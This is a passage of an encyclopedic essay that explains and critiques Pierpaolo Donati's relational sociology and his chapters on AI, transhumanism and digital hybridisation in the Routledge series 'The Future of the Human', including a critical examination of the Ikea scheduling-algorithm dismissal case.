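# Pierpaolo Donati's chapters in "The Future of the Human" series

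## The book series and the ideas Donati brought to it

Routledge published the four books in its social theory series *The Future of the Human* between 2018 and 2021. They are about what artificial intelligence and the technical enhancement of the body mean for the idea of a human being. The contributors belong to the Centre for Social Ontology, a small international research group. Social ontology is the study of what kinds of things society consists of. One contributor, the Italian sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, wrote a chapter for every volume.

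The English sociologist Margaret Archer (1943–2023) founded the Centre in 2011 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, according to *Professor Margaret Archer*, a profile by ISRF, the foundation whose chair she held there. The Centre later moved to the University of Warwick and then to Grenoble. In the interview *Contributions to realist social theory*, Archer and Morgan (2020) discuss the Centre's first project, which produced five volumes between 2013 and 2017. About ten theorists, including Donati, met once a year to discuss whether the world was heading for a society in which change prevails over stability, but they decided against announcing such a society.

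Emerging technology and the effects of its spread on human beings were recurring themes in that work. The group began a new series on these themes in 2017, as Carrigan and Porpora explain in *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti’s Posthumanism* (2021), the online version of their introduction to the third volume. The series is about who or what counts as a human being once technology supplements human biology, and what follows for rights and democracy. Routledge presents the books as a defence of "human essentialism", the view that some capacities and liabilities belong to human beings alone. Not every contributor held this view. Archer departed from it furthest, since she came to argue that an AI could be a person.

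*Realist Responses to Post-Human Society*, edited by Al-Amoudi and Morgan, deals with the boundary of the human and the technologies that blur it. In *Post-Human Institutions and Organizations*, Al-Amoudi and Lazega turned to smart machines in households, companies, health care and the military. Carrigan (2021) announced *Post-Human Futures* in February 2021. That book concentrates on artificial intelligence, and Donati's chapter is listed first in its contents. In *What is Essential to Being Human?*, Archer and Maccarini (2021) then asked whether humans have an essence that robots cannot share.

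Routledge had advertised the first book as the start of a trilogy. By the 2020 interview, Morgan was describing a "planned four volume series", and Archer had an essay on friendship between humans and AIs intended for the fourth volume, but it came out in the third. After its introduction, the fourth volume opens with a chapter by the American sociologist Douglas Porpora on love and fear of robots, followed by Archer's reply. A likely reason for the extra volume is that the argument about robots needed more space.

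| Volume | Editors | Date | Donati's chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. *Realist Responses to Post-Human Society: Ex Machina* | Al-Amoudi and Morgan | 2019 (e-book July 2018) | "Transcending the Human: Why, Where, and How?" |
| 2. *Post-Human Institutions and Organizations: Confronting the Matrix* | Al-Amoudi and Lazega | November 2019 | "The Digital Matrix and the Hybridisation of Society" |
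| 3. *Post-Human Futures: Human Enhancement, Artificial Intelligence and Social Theory* | Carrigan and Porpora | 2021 | "Being Human (or What?) in the Digital Matrix Land: The Construction of the Humanted" |
| 4. *What is Essential to Being Human? Can AI Robots Not Share It?* | Archer and Maccarini | July 2021 | "Relational Essentialism" |

Archer co-edited only the last of these. She wrote a chapter for each, though, and from 2017 she was the Centre's General Editor.

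### Donati and Archer before the series

Donati, born in 1946, is a professor at the University of Bologna and a former president of the Italian Sociological Association. He founded relational sociology, the theory that society consists of relations, which have qualities and effects that cannot be reduced to the individuals in them. He makes this claim most strongly in his 2021 book *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking*, where he argues that society "is relationship" rather than something that has relationships.

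Donati disagrees with most of the many sociologists who call themselves relational, as did Archer. In *The Relational Subject* (2015), Donati and Archer criticize the individualism of rational choice theory, which explains society by the preferences of separate persons. They criticize the North American relational sociologists just as strongly for, in their view, reducing persons to nodes in a network and relations to an endless series of "transactions". Such an account leaves out friends, parents and fellow workers, and the care and commitment that move them to act.

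Donati and Archer propose that a relation affects both the people in it and others outside it. Their proposal also changes what "we" means. Philosophers such as John Searle and Margaret Gilbert had explained a "we" by shared intentions, with people thinking the same thing together. Donati and Archer explain it by how people orient themselves towards the good or bad things their relation has produced, which does not require them to think alike. The two agreed on all this four years before they published opposing views about robots.

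They also shared a philosophy, critical realism, which holds that society has real structures and causal powers beyond what observers can see directly. The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar laid its foundations in the 1970s. Archer's favourite example is schooling. In the 1960s, English and French education had the same components (schools, teachers, students, texts), but only the French system was centralised. Centralisation is a property of the whole system rather than of any teacher, and it had effects of its own. English teachers could start changes from within, while in France most change had to pass through national politics.

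The philosopher Peter Manicas asked why structures should count as causes at all if they work only through what people do. Archer answers, in the interview with Morgan, that the wires bringing electricity into a house do not make the generators irrelevant. In the same way, people transmit the power of a structure without inventing it on the spot. This is a good answer for a school system, which existed before its present teachers and will probably outlast them. Donati needs it to work for a friendship too, but it is less clear that it does, because a friendship does not exist before or after the two friends.

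### What lies between two people

Suppose two old friends, Ines and Martin, share a flat. Martin loses his job. Ines starts paying more of the rent without mentioning it, to spare his feelings. Martin notices, feels that he is a burden, and avoids her. Ines thinks he wants to be left alone and stops asking him to dinner. After some months, neither can mention money and both dread evenings at home, though neither has done anything unkind.

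In *Social life and the enigma of the relationship*, Donati (2019) gives the similar cases of a couple who no longer understand each other and a friend who wrongs us. He argues that in such moments we discover that something besides the other person's behaviour is at stake, which he calls "what is between us". He regards the relation as an emergent effect, which means that the interaction of parts produces it and it has properties none of the parts has alone. Ines is relaxed with her colleagues and Martin with his brother, and the tension exists only between the two of them. Donati credits the German sociologist Georg Simmel with first describing this "third" element, which Simmel called an effect of reciprocity.

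The word "relation" has two easily confused senses here. In the 2021 book Donati compares it to "association", which can mean the act of joining together or the organisation that results. Likewise, a relation is both the interaction between Ines and Martin and the more or less stable thing that comes out of it. For Donati, that stable thing includes both what the relation means to the people in it and the bond that ties them whether they think about it or not. Ines and Martin's idea of what friends owe each other is part of the meaning, and their lease is part of the bond. This is why he rejects the theory of Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, for whom society consists only of communication.

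Donati believes that a relation is an entity in its own right. A sceptic will say that the relation between Ines and Martin is only what each believes about the other and about the other's beliefs. Donati replies that people matter to us as a mother, a colleague or a neighbour, regardless of their personal qualities and whether we like them. He also points out that families and companies turn out differently from what their members intended. This second point proves little by itself, since individualists often explain unintended consequences too. But Donati makes a more specific claim, that the outcome depends on the kind of relations people have with one another. For example, a protest movement that is merely the sum of individual actions will end up somewhere different from one whose members steer it together. This claim could be tested by taking similar people, changing their relations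 and seeing whether the result changes. One can accept it without deciding whether a relation is an entity in its own right.

Relational goods and evils are the parts of the theory used most later. A relational good is a benefit, such as trust or friendship, that exists only in and through a relation and that the people in it share. Ines and Martin had one when they could talk about anything. Neither could have had that alone or kept it once the other stopped taking part. A road or a public garden is different because people can use it without having anything to do with each other. The two friends now have a relational evil, a harm that exists in the same way, and they share it although neither is to blame.

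Donati thinks relational evils are much more likely than relational goods, because a relational good has to unite people while preserving their differences, which is difficult. He also holds that relational goods have no functional equivalents, meaning that people cannot get the same good another way and nobody can standardise such a relation or reproduce it automatically. This seems right for a particular friendship. It is less obvious for another of his examples, collaboration between people with opposing interests, since a team that loses a member can often rebuild its cooperation with a newcomer. Whether he is right matters because a machine that supplied the same good would be a functional equivalent.

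### Reflexivity, change and the first-person perspective

Ines and Martin will have to think about their trouble to get out of it, and Donati and Archer disagreed about such thinking even before they wrote about robots. Archer defines reflexivity as people's regular use of their ability "to consider themselves in relation to their (social) contexts and vice versa". In her account, it takes the form of an internal conversation. For example, Ines lies awake, works out what she cares about most, and decides what to do. Archer based three books on interviews about such conversations and found that people conduct them differently. Some need to talk a decision through with others before they act, some go straight from thought to action, some keep criticising their own conclusions, and some find that thinking only deepens their distress.

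Relational reflexivity means thinking about and acting on the relation itself. Ines asks what has happened to her friendship with Martin and how it is affecting them both, instead of what she should do about him. This gives them more options than carrying on or moving out. For example, Martin might propose treating the extra rent as a loan to be repaid by a set date. Donati calls such moves relational feedbacks, in which people change the terms of the relation instead of accepting or rejecting it as it stands.

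Archer knew about this kind of thinking. Carrigan (2013), in *The Reflexive Imperative and Relational Reflexivity*, quotes a passage from her 2012 book in which respect for the relational goods of family life leads to a commitment to "fostering the relationship itself". Archer and Donati disagree about what connects social structure with action. Archer thinks it is the person's internal conversation, while Donati thinks it is relational reflexivity. He adds that the relation has a reflexivity of its own, which he explains as feedback. On that reading, he is claiming only that what happens in a friendship, for example, changes the friendship, which changes what happens next.

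In the article *What is a person?* (2024), written after Archer's death, Donati still worries that her theory "places too much power in the Self". He thinks networks of family, friends and colleagues shape the internal conversation more than she allowed, though he accepts that she never meant to describe a self-sufficient individual.

He had no such reservations about her method. Morphogenesis is Archer's term for the process by which interaction changes a social structure, a culture or the people involved. When interaction leaves these unchanged, she calls it morphostasis. She divides the process into phases. At T1, an existing structure conditions what people do. Between T2 and T3, they interact. By T4, the structure has changed or stayed the same, and T4 becomes the T1 of the next cycle.

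At T1, the flatmates are old friends with an unspoken rule that friends do not count money. They then spend months being tactful with each other. By T4, their friendship has a forbidden subject, and they have changed too. Ines is more guarded and Martin is ashamed. Archer calls this second change "double morphogenesis". Anyone who met them only at T4 would probably conclude that they were cold people. Donati treats the scheme as a fundamental tool, but uses it mainly to study what happens to the relation.

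The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held that what makes something a person is the first-person perspective, the capacity to think of oneself as oneself. Martin may notice that somebody in the flat has stopped saying good morning, but without a first-person perspective he could not think that he himself is the one who has stopped. Baker's definition does not refer to flesh and blood or to other people. Archer reads Baker as requiring a body of some kind, though not necessarily an organic one. She describes her own notion of reflexivity as more demanding, because it also has the "I" consider what to do in a social context. Archer and Donati both start from Baker in their later dispute, in which Archer argues that an AI could become a person and Donati objects that the perspective of a single self is not enough.

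Donati's four chapters share the claim that what is distinctively human lies in relations between people, and that robots cannot take part in these relations as persons do. He therefore holds that we must judge digital technologies by "which human relationships emerge" from their use, as he puts it in the abstract of *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix* (2019).

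## Transcending the human through relationships

Donati's chapter in the first volume, "Transcending the Human: Why, Where, and How?", argues against the hope that technology will free us from all human limits. In the abstract, he argues that people do go beyond themselves, but through relationships with others rather than by becoming enhanced individuals or building human-like machines. In September 2019 he restated the argument step by step in the open-access article *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix*.

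### What counts as transcending

Donati does not count using a tool as transcending the human. A dishwasher frees its owner from a chore, but the owner remains the same kind of being. Enhancement goes further, as when an implant restores someone's hearing, but he accepts it if the person keeps their identity. He objects to selecting certain human qualities and building on them until the result is "more than human", which he takes to mean "other than human". He would call it dehumanisation to create a being with a vastly enlarged human memory and no need for company, because dehumanisation is the denial of characteristics that are uniquely human or that make up human nature. He admits that the concept lacks a systematic theory, which is a serious gap because the line between enhancing people and replacing them depends on it.

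Other members of the group distinguished the trans-human from the post-human more explicitly. Carrigan (2018), in *The social ontology of trans-human life*, credits another contributor, Andrea Maccarini, with separating trans-human change in human beings from a post-human society of radically different subjects. Carrigan noticed that many in the group were open to the first but rejected the second. In his article, Donati condemns posthuman and transhumanist ideologies together. He is milder in his chapter for Carrigan and Porpora's *Post-Human Futures*, where he sums up his earlier thesis by saying that digital enhancement is more human the more it allows relationships that humanise the person, a standard some technologies could meet.

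The argument in the article has four steps:

1. A person acting alone remains only themselves, however much technology augments them.
2. People go beyond themselves in relations with others.
3. Those relations have effects that nothing else can produce.
4. So technology cannot do the transcending, though it can help people who do.

Donati uses "acting alone" to mean what the American sociologist Talcott Parsons called a "unit act", a single action considered by itself. Suppose Martin took a drug that let him work twenty hours a day. He would get more done, but he would still be acting as Martin. This is easy to accept mainly because it is close to true by definition. If transcending oneself means coming out of oneself towards another person, no solitary act can qualify. A transhumanist who hopes to live for three hundred years uses "transcending" to mean exceeding the limits of the species,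 which a drug might make possible. Donati and the transhumanist could agree on all the facts and still disagree about which kind of transcendence is worth wanting.

People also seem to change deeply on their own, as when someone gives up drinking after a night of hard thinking. Donati could reply that this person has changed a relation within themselves, since the chapter's abstract refers to an "internal as well as external relationality". But then they have gone beyond themselves without anyone else, and the first two steps need weakening.

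Donati (2015), in *La vita come relazione e il suo enigma* ("Life as relation and its enigma"), defends these steps against Karol Wojtyła, the philosopher who later became Pope John Paul II. Wojtyła held that persons transcend themselves in action, and that an account of community must rest on an account of the person, since otherwise we may overlook what makes it a community of persons. This worry is reasonable, because Ines and Martin must be persons for their relation to be a friendship. Donati's best reply, in the 2019 article, is that people come into existence within a context of existing relations. Nobody is a finished person before being a son or a neighbour. This shows that persons and relations develop together, but it doesn't show that relations come first.

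The third step depends on Donati's view that relational goods have no functional equivalents. When a child calls a robot their best friend, Donati believes the child has only a series of exchanges, which may be useful and satisfying but lack the qualities of friendship. To show this, he needs to name something that friendship produces and the exchanges do not. He proposes joint management of the relation itself, the kind Ines and Martin would need to renegotiate the rent.

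His answers to the title's three questions follow from these steps. He thinks people want to transcend the human because they have always resented their limits, but that a crisis of human relations now drives the search for something posthuman. He links this crisis to one of collective faith and explains both by a loss of reciprocity. He gives no figures for either decline, and the link to transhumanism is speculative. Fear of illness and death would explain much of its appeal just as well. He locates transcendence in the relation between persons and argues that it happens through relational reflexivity, which includes judging whether the relation is good or bad in itself.

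Donati observes that when a situation troubles us, the fastest response is to look for a device. Ines and Martin could install an app that divides the bills according to income. If they still dreaded their evenings together, they would have solved the wrong problem. But the app might get them talking by showing them both the figures. Donati can accept this, since he expects sophisticated machines to help people transcend themselves.

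### Two pictures of evolution, and a third

Donati contrasts his view with two pictures of human evolution. In the first, which he calls Western, science and technology produce beings with superhuman abilities. His example is Luciano Floridi's *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015), the book of a European Commission project that the Italian philosopher chaired. Floridi coined "onlife" for a life so connected that it no longer makes sense to ask whether one is online or offline. Donati objects to contributions to it in which, as he reads them, humanity is a "beautiful glitch" of evolution and "more tech makes us more human". He argues that anyone who believes the second slogan cannot distinguish technologies that let people keep their identity from those that enslave them.

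This is a good objection to the slogan. But the manifesto at the centre of the book is closer to Donati's position. Floridi and his colleagues warn against the dream of omnipotence and ask policymakers to think of the self as an "inherently relational free self". They want to protect people's attention, partly because empathy and collaboration depend on it. Unlike Donati, they list technological artefacts alongside other people as things we seek relationships with. They also advise against looking for a "transcendental place" outside technology from which to judge it, whereas Donati thinks we need something like that.

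In the picture Donati calls Eastern, the world continually brings new things into existence. Human and non-human are parts of one process, so there is no boundary to transcend. For instance, one could say that a car controls its driver as much as the driver controls the car. Donati also mentions the *fa'afafine* of Samoa, whose social role is neither male nor female, and fictional beings that some Asian cultures treat as real. His main source is Bilimoria's *Why Is There Nothing Rather Than Something?* (2012), where he finds the idea of a machine that creates nothingness. He believes the two pictures are merging into a global culture of endless upgrading.

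This account is unfair to both Eastern thought and Bilimoria. The essay is about negation and non-being in logic and metaphysics, not human evolution, and starts from Leibniz's question of why there is something rather than nothing. Bilimoria covers Indian schools that disagreed with one another. Buddhists, for example, denied the permanent self that Brahmanical thinkers affirmed. Bilimoria also discusses Aquinas, Hegel and Heidegger. The subject is not peculiarly Eastern either, since philosophers in China, India and Greece all turned to "what is not" around the fifth century BCE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nothingness*. The machine is a joke in Bilimoria's closing lines. Just before it, Bilimoria suggests that thinking about nothingness might restrain the excesses of technological culture. Donati quotes this passage but does not mention that it makes Bilimoria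 something of an ally.

Donati could drop the Eastern picture without losing much, because none of the four steps depends on it. In the third picture, his own, transcendence is a relation that emerges between what exists and what could exist. For example, when two strangers become friends, they create a friendship that was previously just a possibility, and it then changes them both. Donati regards this "relational order" as one of the unobserved mechanisms that critical realists look for behind events.

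Donati also extends this idea to the cosmos. He writes that any creation begins with a Being that transcends itself by relating to Non-Being, and that neither can exist in isolation. This is surprisingly close to the Buddhist idea Bilimoria discusses, that things arise only in dependence on one another. But Donati begins with a Being, while the Vedic hymn Bilimoria quotes begins with neither being nor non-being.

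### Baker and the older personalism

Donati thinks that appealing to each person's first-person perspective, which no upgrade may destroy, is too weak a defence against the technological picture, because Baker's version of this defence gives up the body. In a passage he quotes, Baker imagines synthetic parts replacing her body until it is no longer a human animal, and says she would still exist as long as her first-person perspective remained intact. On this "constitution view", a human person is a person constituted by a human body.

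Donati compares this to the relation between bronze and a bronze statue. He accuses Baker of splitting mind from body and returning to Descartes, for whom the thinking self was certain and the body was only extended matter. He also calls her view "a-relational" because she separates being human from being a person and, he says, ignores how social relations shape the first-person perspective.

The charge that Baker splits mind from body does not succeed as it stands. In the passages Donati quotes, she describes human persons as material beings, does not appeal to immaterial souls, and attributes first-person thought to natural selection. The statue comparison even helps her, since a statue is not a second object alongside its bronze. Her claim is about what it takes for a person to go on existing, so she can accept that a new body would change how someone thinks and how others treat them.

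But Donati makes a better point here, which is that minds and bodies constantly affect each other, whereas a statue does nothing to its bronze. Someone who loses their hearing may withdraw from friends and come to think of themselves differently. They are still the same person in Baker's sense, but that does not tell us whether the change was good for them. This is enough to reject the idea that altering the body is harmless as long as self-awareness survives.

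The accusation that Baker ignores social relations also looks too strong, since Donati's own reference list includes her article "Human Persons as Social Entities". She could hold that people need others to develop a first-person perspective without holding that relations are what make them persons. In *Vulcans, Klingons, and humans*, a chapter in the same volume as Donati's, Porpora combines a social account of persons with a wide definition of them. He argues that persons emerge from communities and that any "thou" that can communicate with linguistic understanding is a person with rights.

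Donati finds a similar individualism in older personalism, a tradition much closer to his own that puts the human person at the centre of ethics. Personalists expected good people to produce good relations more or less spontaneously. He makes a related criticism of Aristotle's view that humans are social by nature and that a virtuous life therefore also serves the common good. Ines and Martin are a counterexample, because their tact caused the damage.

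Donati concludes that a person is human, and becomes more so, "if and to the extent that" they generate relationships that support relational goods. Taken literally, this means a hermit is less human than someone with many friends. Donati can avoid this result by distinguishing the relational constitution that everyone has from what people make of it. He includes both ideas in the article but conflates them in this formula.

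### The enigma and the theological matrix

In the abstract, Donati writes that the distinction between human and non-human "contains an enigma" about both how body and mind belong together in a person and how people manage to generate relational goods. In *Social life and the enigma of the relationship*, he frames it as the question "why must we live with others?" He says that we can get what we love only by going through strangers, without becoming like them, and that the relation is made "by" individuals but not "of" them.

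One of Donati's examples of an "enigma" is the modern command to be free and depend on nobody. Whoever obeys it is following an order and so is not free. Donati escapes the trap by redefining freedom as choosing whom to depend on. The word "enigma" is useful here because people cannot get out of such a trap by trying harder, and have to change the terms of the relation. In other cases, it can make ordinary difficulties sound mysterious.

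Donati thinks they need a wider source of meaning to do this. A couple, for example, needs some idea of what love is and what it is for. He thinks such ideas belong to a symbolic code, a set of symbols with rules for using them to interpret the world. When the symbols refer to ultimate realities and the rules follow first principles, he calls the code a "theological matrix". He insists that he does not mean the dogmas of a particular faith or a theology based on revelation. He thinks every great culture has such a code and all sociologies depend on one. If so, even an atheist has a theological matrix, and accepting the premise does not require religious belief.

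In 2015 Donati had gone further, writing that "only a specific theological matrix" can make sense of an ontology with relation at its centre. His model was the Christian Trinity, in which Father and Son generate a "we-relation", the Holy Spirit, so that unity and difference coexist. He also replaced "Spirit" with "Relation" in St Paul's lines about the Spirit helping us in our weakness. His comment on these lines, about feeling confused and fragile when we do not know what to do with others, reappears almost word for word in the 2019 article, which leaves out St Paul. Yet in a footnote to the 2015 text he left open whether a relational ontology could do without a theological matrix.

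An idea with a religious origin does not have to remain religious. An atheist could accept all four steps of the argument about technology and also agree that couples need a shared sense of what their love is for.

Donati holds that human dignity makes sense only if there is a reality that society did not produce, besides the one it did. But people produce cultural codes, so if the theological matrix is only a code, it cannot be the foundation he wants for dignity. The code would have to be true of something beyond society. This need not be the Christian God, since a secular philosopher can also believe that human dignity does not depend on what any society thinks. But the premise that dignity has a basis beyond society is still metaphysical, and sociology cannot supply it. Donati (1995), in *Theology and sociology facing the future*, proposed a framework in which the two disciplines interact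 while each keeps its autonomy. He can maintain that autonomy when he argues about technology, but not when he argues about dignity.

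## How digital technology changes people and their relationships

Donati's second and third chapters are about how people change when they live among digital machines, and less about whether a robot can be human. "The Digital Matrix and the Hybridisation of Society" describes the process, and "Being Human (or What?) in the Digital Matrix Land" describes the kind of person who results. Donati restated the earlier chapter's argument in the open-access *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations* (2021), and gave a slightly fuller version the same year in *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking*.

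### Code, equipment and money

Donati borrows the word "matrix" from the 1999 film in which machines keep people in a simulated world, but he uses "digital technological matrix" for something partly cultural and partly material. The cultural part is the worldwide symbolic code from which people make digital devices, and the material part is all the machines and systems that result. These devices help or replace human action, either by coming between people or by making their relations unnecessary. A self-checkout till, for example, replaces a cashier and also spreads the idea that buying food need not involve talking to anyone.

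Donati thinks this code tends to become dominant, much as modern culture displaced traditional cultures. It would then serve as a theological matrix, with endless evolution as its ultimate value. He calls this a trend because several cultures coexist in any society.

Donati compares the digital code with money to explain how a code could dominate. Talcott Parsons treated money, power, influence and commitment to values as general means by which people get others to cooperate. Donati holds that in modern society money subordinated the other three. For instance, rich people buy influence, and a hospital has to defend its commitment to care in terms of its budget. He believes the digital code now subordinates symbols of every kind, including justice and injustice, or life and death. For example, an employer who uses software to sort job applicants has to express "reliable" as a number, and applicants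 soon start trying to raise that number.

The comparison between money and digital code is weak in one respect. Money ranks a house and a holiday by putting them on one scale, but binary code can represent a love letter and a tax return without ranking them. Other values become subordinate because of the purpose people write the software for, which is often profit. Donati himself says that money still has its old role. Digital code may therefore extend money's influence rather than replace money, in which case the remedy has as much to do with who owns the software as with culture.

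### How hybridisation works

Hybridisation is the mixing of digital machines and their ways of operating with human identities, relations and organisations. Donati describes it using Archer's morphogenetic cycle, which he applies twice, once to social structure and once to culture, with the person between the two.

Donati mentions a French debate about robots in elderly care. Suppose a care home buys a robot for its night rounds, and Carla is the night nurse. At T1, the robot joins the network, and Carla's job changes from visiting residents to answering alerts. Between T2 and T3, everyone adjusts. By T4, the home has a "structural hybrid", in which residents tell the robot about their pain and the robot alerts Carla. At T5, the change affects how Carla sees herself, and she begins to see her work as keeping the list of alerts short. Between T6 and T7, she and her colleagues talk about their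 nights in these terms. By T8, they share a "cultural hybrid", the belief that a short list means a good night. The home chooses its next machine with that belief in mind, and the cycle starts again.

The change can also start in culture. If the staff adopted a program that scores residents' wellbeing, their ideas would change before their jobs did. In both cases Carla is passive towards one side and active towards the other. The two sides may also conflict, for example if she spends her nights answering alerts but still thinks nursing means sitting with people.

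Donati contrasts digital with analogue and real with fictitious, so something digital can also be real. For example, Ines's text message to Martin is digital and real, while Martin's forced cheerfulness at dinner is analogue and fictitious. Hybrids arise when people mix these kinds of relation. Donati also claims that the internet is a quantum network which transmits qubits and so "dematerialises" human agency. This is wrong because the internet carries ordinary bits, but Carla's story does not depend on the claim.

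Archer rejects the concept of hybridity. In an essay on friendship between humans and AI robots, she points out that people have enhanced themselves throughout recorded history. Pastoralism made them taller and stronger through better food, and prostheses and pacemakers came later. She argues that if humans have always been hybrids, the concept explains little about their relationship with the latest robots. She prefers to speak of synergy, meaning that humans and AIs work together.

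Donati can answer that a pacemaker is the wrong comparison because he is talking about ways of relating, not bodies. But a clock would be a good comparison, since factory clocks changed how workers dealt with their employers and families. His better answer is his definition of a hybridised organisation as one that gives digital technology some autonomy in making and carrying out decisions. Factory clocks had no such autonomy, so the concept withstands Archer's objection more easily for organisations than for individuals.

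### Reflexivity towards the machine

Two nurses could work with the same robot and change in different ways. Donati attributes the difference to their reflexivity, adapting the types Archer found in her interviews. Most of the type names below come from his 2021 book, and the examples continue Carla's story.

| Reflexivity | How the person relates to the machine | Carla's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
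| Conformist | Identifies with the digital code | She takes the alert list as the truth about her residents |
| Independent | Uses the machine as a simple tool | She reads the alerts as she would a thermometer |
| Critical | Compares digital and analogue ways of relating, and redefines what the machine is for | She notices that residents hide their fears from the robot, and uses it only for lifting |
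| Impaired | Becomes absorbed in a routine | She answers alerts all night and no longer wonders how anyone is |
| Fractured | Mixes the two ways at random | She trusts the alerts on some nights and her own eyes on others |

Donati favours the critical type. He adds that the network has its own feedback, so Carla's reflections may achieve little if the home's managers look only at the alerts.

This argument risks being circular, because Donati also says that digital technology alters people's reflexivity. If Carla stops reflecting, the robot may have caused this, or it may have gained influence over her because she already reflected so little. The morphogenetic cycle allows for both, because her habits before T1 can affect what happens by T4, which then affects her habits. But to tell them apart, a researcher would have to study Carla before the robot arrived, and Donati does not cite a study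 of this kind.

### The family that is "alone, together"

The second chapter's main example of a changed relationship is the family. In *Digital society's techno-totalitarian matrix*, their introduction to the volume, Al-Amoudi and Lazega quote Donati's description of the hybridised family as one "in which everyone is 'alone, together'". Its members keep to themselves inside the home, while their identities travel in the public space of the matrix. For example, four people might sit on one sofa while each messages someone else.

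Donati had helped to study such families by writing the theoretical chapter of a 2017 report by CISF, an Italian centre for family research. The report's survey covered 3,708 people, and its results are milder than his phrase. In slides on the report, CISF (2018) reported a score of 4.24 out of 10 for the statement that family members in the same room each use their own device. Having someone regularly use a smartphone at dinner scored 2.54, while dining with the television on scored 6.49, so television was more common at dinner than smartphones.

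Mion summarises the report in *Cambiano le relazioni familiari nell'era della comunicazione tecnologica?* (2018). The researchers found little cause for alarm about poorer family relations, and Donati judged the effects on cohesion generally more positive than negative. Single parents with small children made especially heavy use of the technology, which can help a family stay in touch when its members live apart. Heavy users tended to come from families whose ties were already weakening, so the researchers suspected that the devices were a convenient way to manage individualism rather than its cause. But only 7.3 per cent of interviewees were under 35, although the young were the group most affected.

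Later surveys fit Donati's view somewhat better. Pasta (2024), in *La "famiglia ibridata"*, compares CISF data from 2017 to 2022 and finds that families mostly enjoy digital media but also very often feel obliged to use them. This kind of obligation is relational, since someone who dislikes the family chat group can stay in it because leaving would offend a relative.

The rest of Donati's evidence is thin. Several items that he lists as research findings are general statements, such as the claim that digital relations remove the randomness that makes life interesting. He does cite one useful study, by Laaser and Bolton (2017), which found that electronic performance monitoring in British bank branches made relations between co-workers more detached and more hostile. But the banks introduced the technology along with stricter management, and either could have caused this.

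### The Ikea worker and the algorithm

The same difficulty affects Donati's most detailed case. As he tells it, on 21 November 2017 an Ikea algorithm dismissed Marica Ricutti, a 39-year-old mother of two who worked at a store near Milan. It had assigned her a 7 a.m. start, but she came at 9, as on her old shift, because she had to look after her children and take the younger, who was disabled, to therapy. A manager had promised to consider her situation, "but the algorithm worked on its own and fired her". Donati concludes that the algorithm could make decisions but was not a relational subject, because it followed its rules without regard to her circumstances.

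News reports support much of this. In The Local's *Ikea faces backlash in Italy after laying off single mother* (2017), Ricutti describes the dispute over the two starting times, the therapy, and unwritten assurances of a more flexible schedule. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, quotes a *La Stampa* report that the algorithm set the shifts of Ikea's 6,500 employees in Italy every six months, based on customer flow, the number of workers and each department's needs.

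But it set shifts, and nothing in these reports suggests that it dismissed anyone. Ikea dismissed Ricutti on disciplinary grounds, and she challenged the decision in court. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, giudice respinge ricorso mamma licenziata*, the judge found that the company had tried to meet her needs when it changed the shifts, and that her conduct had damaged the trust between employer and worker. In November 2018, a Milan judge rejected her appeal and held that the evidence had "fully confirmed" the employer's allegations (ANSA, 2018), but Donati mentions neither ruling.

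The rulings do not refute Donati, because a lawful dismissal can still be a relational evil, but they do change what the case illustrates. Donati warns that managers will make inhuman decisions and blame the algorithm for them. He calls the algorithm's supposed personality a "convenient managerial fiction", but repeats that fiction when he writes that the algorithm fired Ricutti.

Donati's remedy has three steps, which he calls relational observation, diagnosis and guidance. Observation means describing the problem in its context. Ikea's software counted an empty place in the café at seven as a problem, but not a missed therapy session. An observer following Donati would also consider Ricutti's sons, the manager who had made a promise and the colleagues who might swap with her. Diagnosis means judging whether the system, as people use it, contributes to relational goods or to relational evils.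 Ricutti and the court both thought that trust had broken down, but she blamed a broken promise and the court blamed her conduct. Guidance means changing the software and its use so that people can steer the relations themselves. Ikea could let staff enter commitments that they cannot move, allow swaps, and make a named manager answerable for exceptions. Donati thinks that such supervision will always be necessary, even when AI can take people's relationships into account.

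This is sensible advice, but a good union representative might give it without a theory of relations. It is harder to decide what to do when relations compete. If Ricutti never starts at seven, a colleague must, and that colleague may have children too. Donati compares the people involved to an orchestra or a sports team following a shared cooperative rule. But Ikea had the power to dismiss Ricutti, and Donati does not explain who decides when unequal parties reach different diagnoses. He admits he knows of no working example. His illustration is a self-driving car that detects people and predicts and avoids collisions, but it does not help because avoiding a pedestrian does not create a relational good.

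Al-Amoudi and Lazega see a limit to how impersonal such organisations can become. They rely on the French sociologist Jean-Daniel Reynaud, who held that members of an organisation must keep negotiating "the rules of the game" and that nobody can turn this into a routine. Outside totalitarianism, they expect automation to weaken most people's power to defend their interests in these negotiations, without eliminating personal relations. The Ikea case supports their view. Ricutti bargained with her manager, her colleagues walked out for two hours in solidarity, and a union took up her case, but she still lost her job. Donati's account would benefit from this correction, because his three steps leave out bargaining power.

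### Three possible societies

Donati extends the argument from organisations to whole societies and outlines three scenarios:

- In *adaptive* morphogenesis, society has no goal for its technology. It takes up new devices opportunistically, finds out what harm they do and tries to limit it.
- In *turbulent* morphogenesis, society welcomes every kind of hybrid as progress. People treat robots as human and turn human bodies into machines, with no moral norms settled beforehand.
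- In *relationally steered* morphogenesis, society distinguishes hybrids that humanise from those that do not. Producers and users design technology together so that it enriches human relations and does not absorb or replace them.

Donati prefers steering, though he concedes that it is much harder than reducing harm. In practice, steering is difficult to separate from adapting by trial and error. If Ikea had let managers override the schedule after the protests, it would have been doing both. The difference is that a steered society has a purpose, producing relational goods, and judges its corrections by it.

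For the same reason, Donati finds official principles for AI insufficient. He lists those of the European Union's expert group, which include human oversight, privacy and accountability, and those of the British House of Lords. He thinks they risk being wishful thinking without a clear idea of what a human being is, and that they neglect people's relational nature. The second complaint is too sweeping, because one set of European principles he quotes, for robotics, includes preventing the use of technology to promote the loss of social ties. His own standard is at least as open to the charge of wishful thinking, since it has no way of being measured and nobody to enforce it.

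### The humanted and the relational test

In the chapter for Carrigan and Porpora's volume, Donati adds a history in three phases. Before the digital matrix, people design and master machines that do not think, and everyone can tell a human relation from a mechanical one. He calls the human of this phase *Homo faber*, man the maker. During the transition, machines become more intelligent and autonomous, and dealing with them starts to redefine the people who use them. The human of this phase is *Homo aedificatus*, constructed man. In a society driven by the matrix, *Homo digitalis* has grown used to digital relations and takes on their features. Donati calls such a person the "humanted", short for "human augmented".

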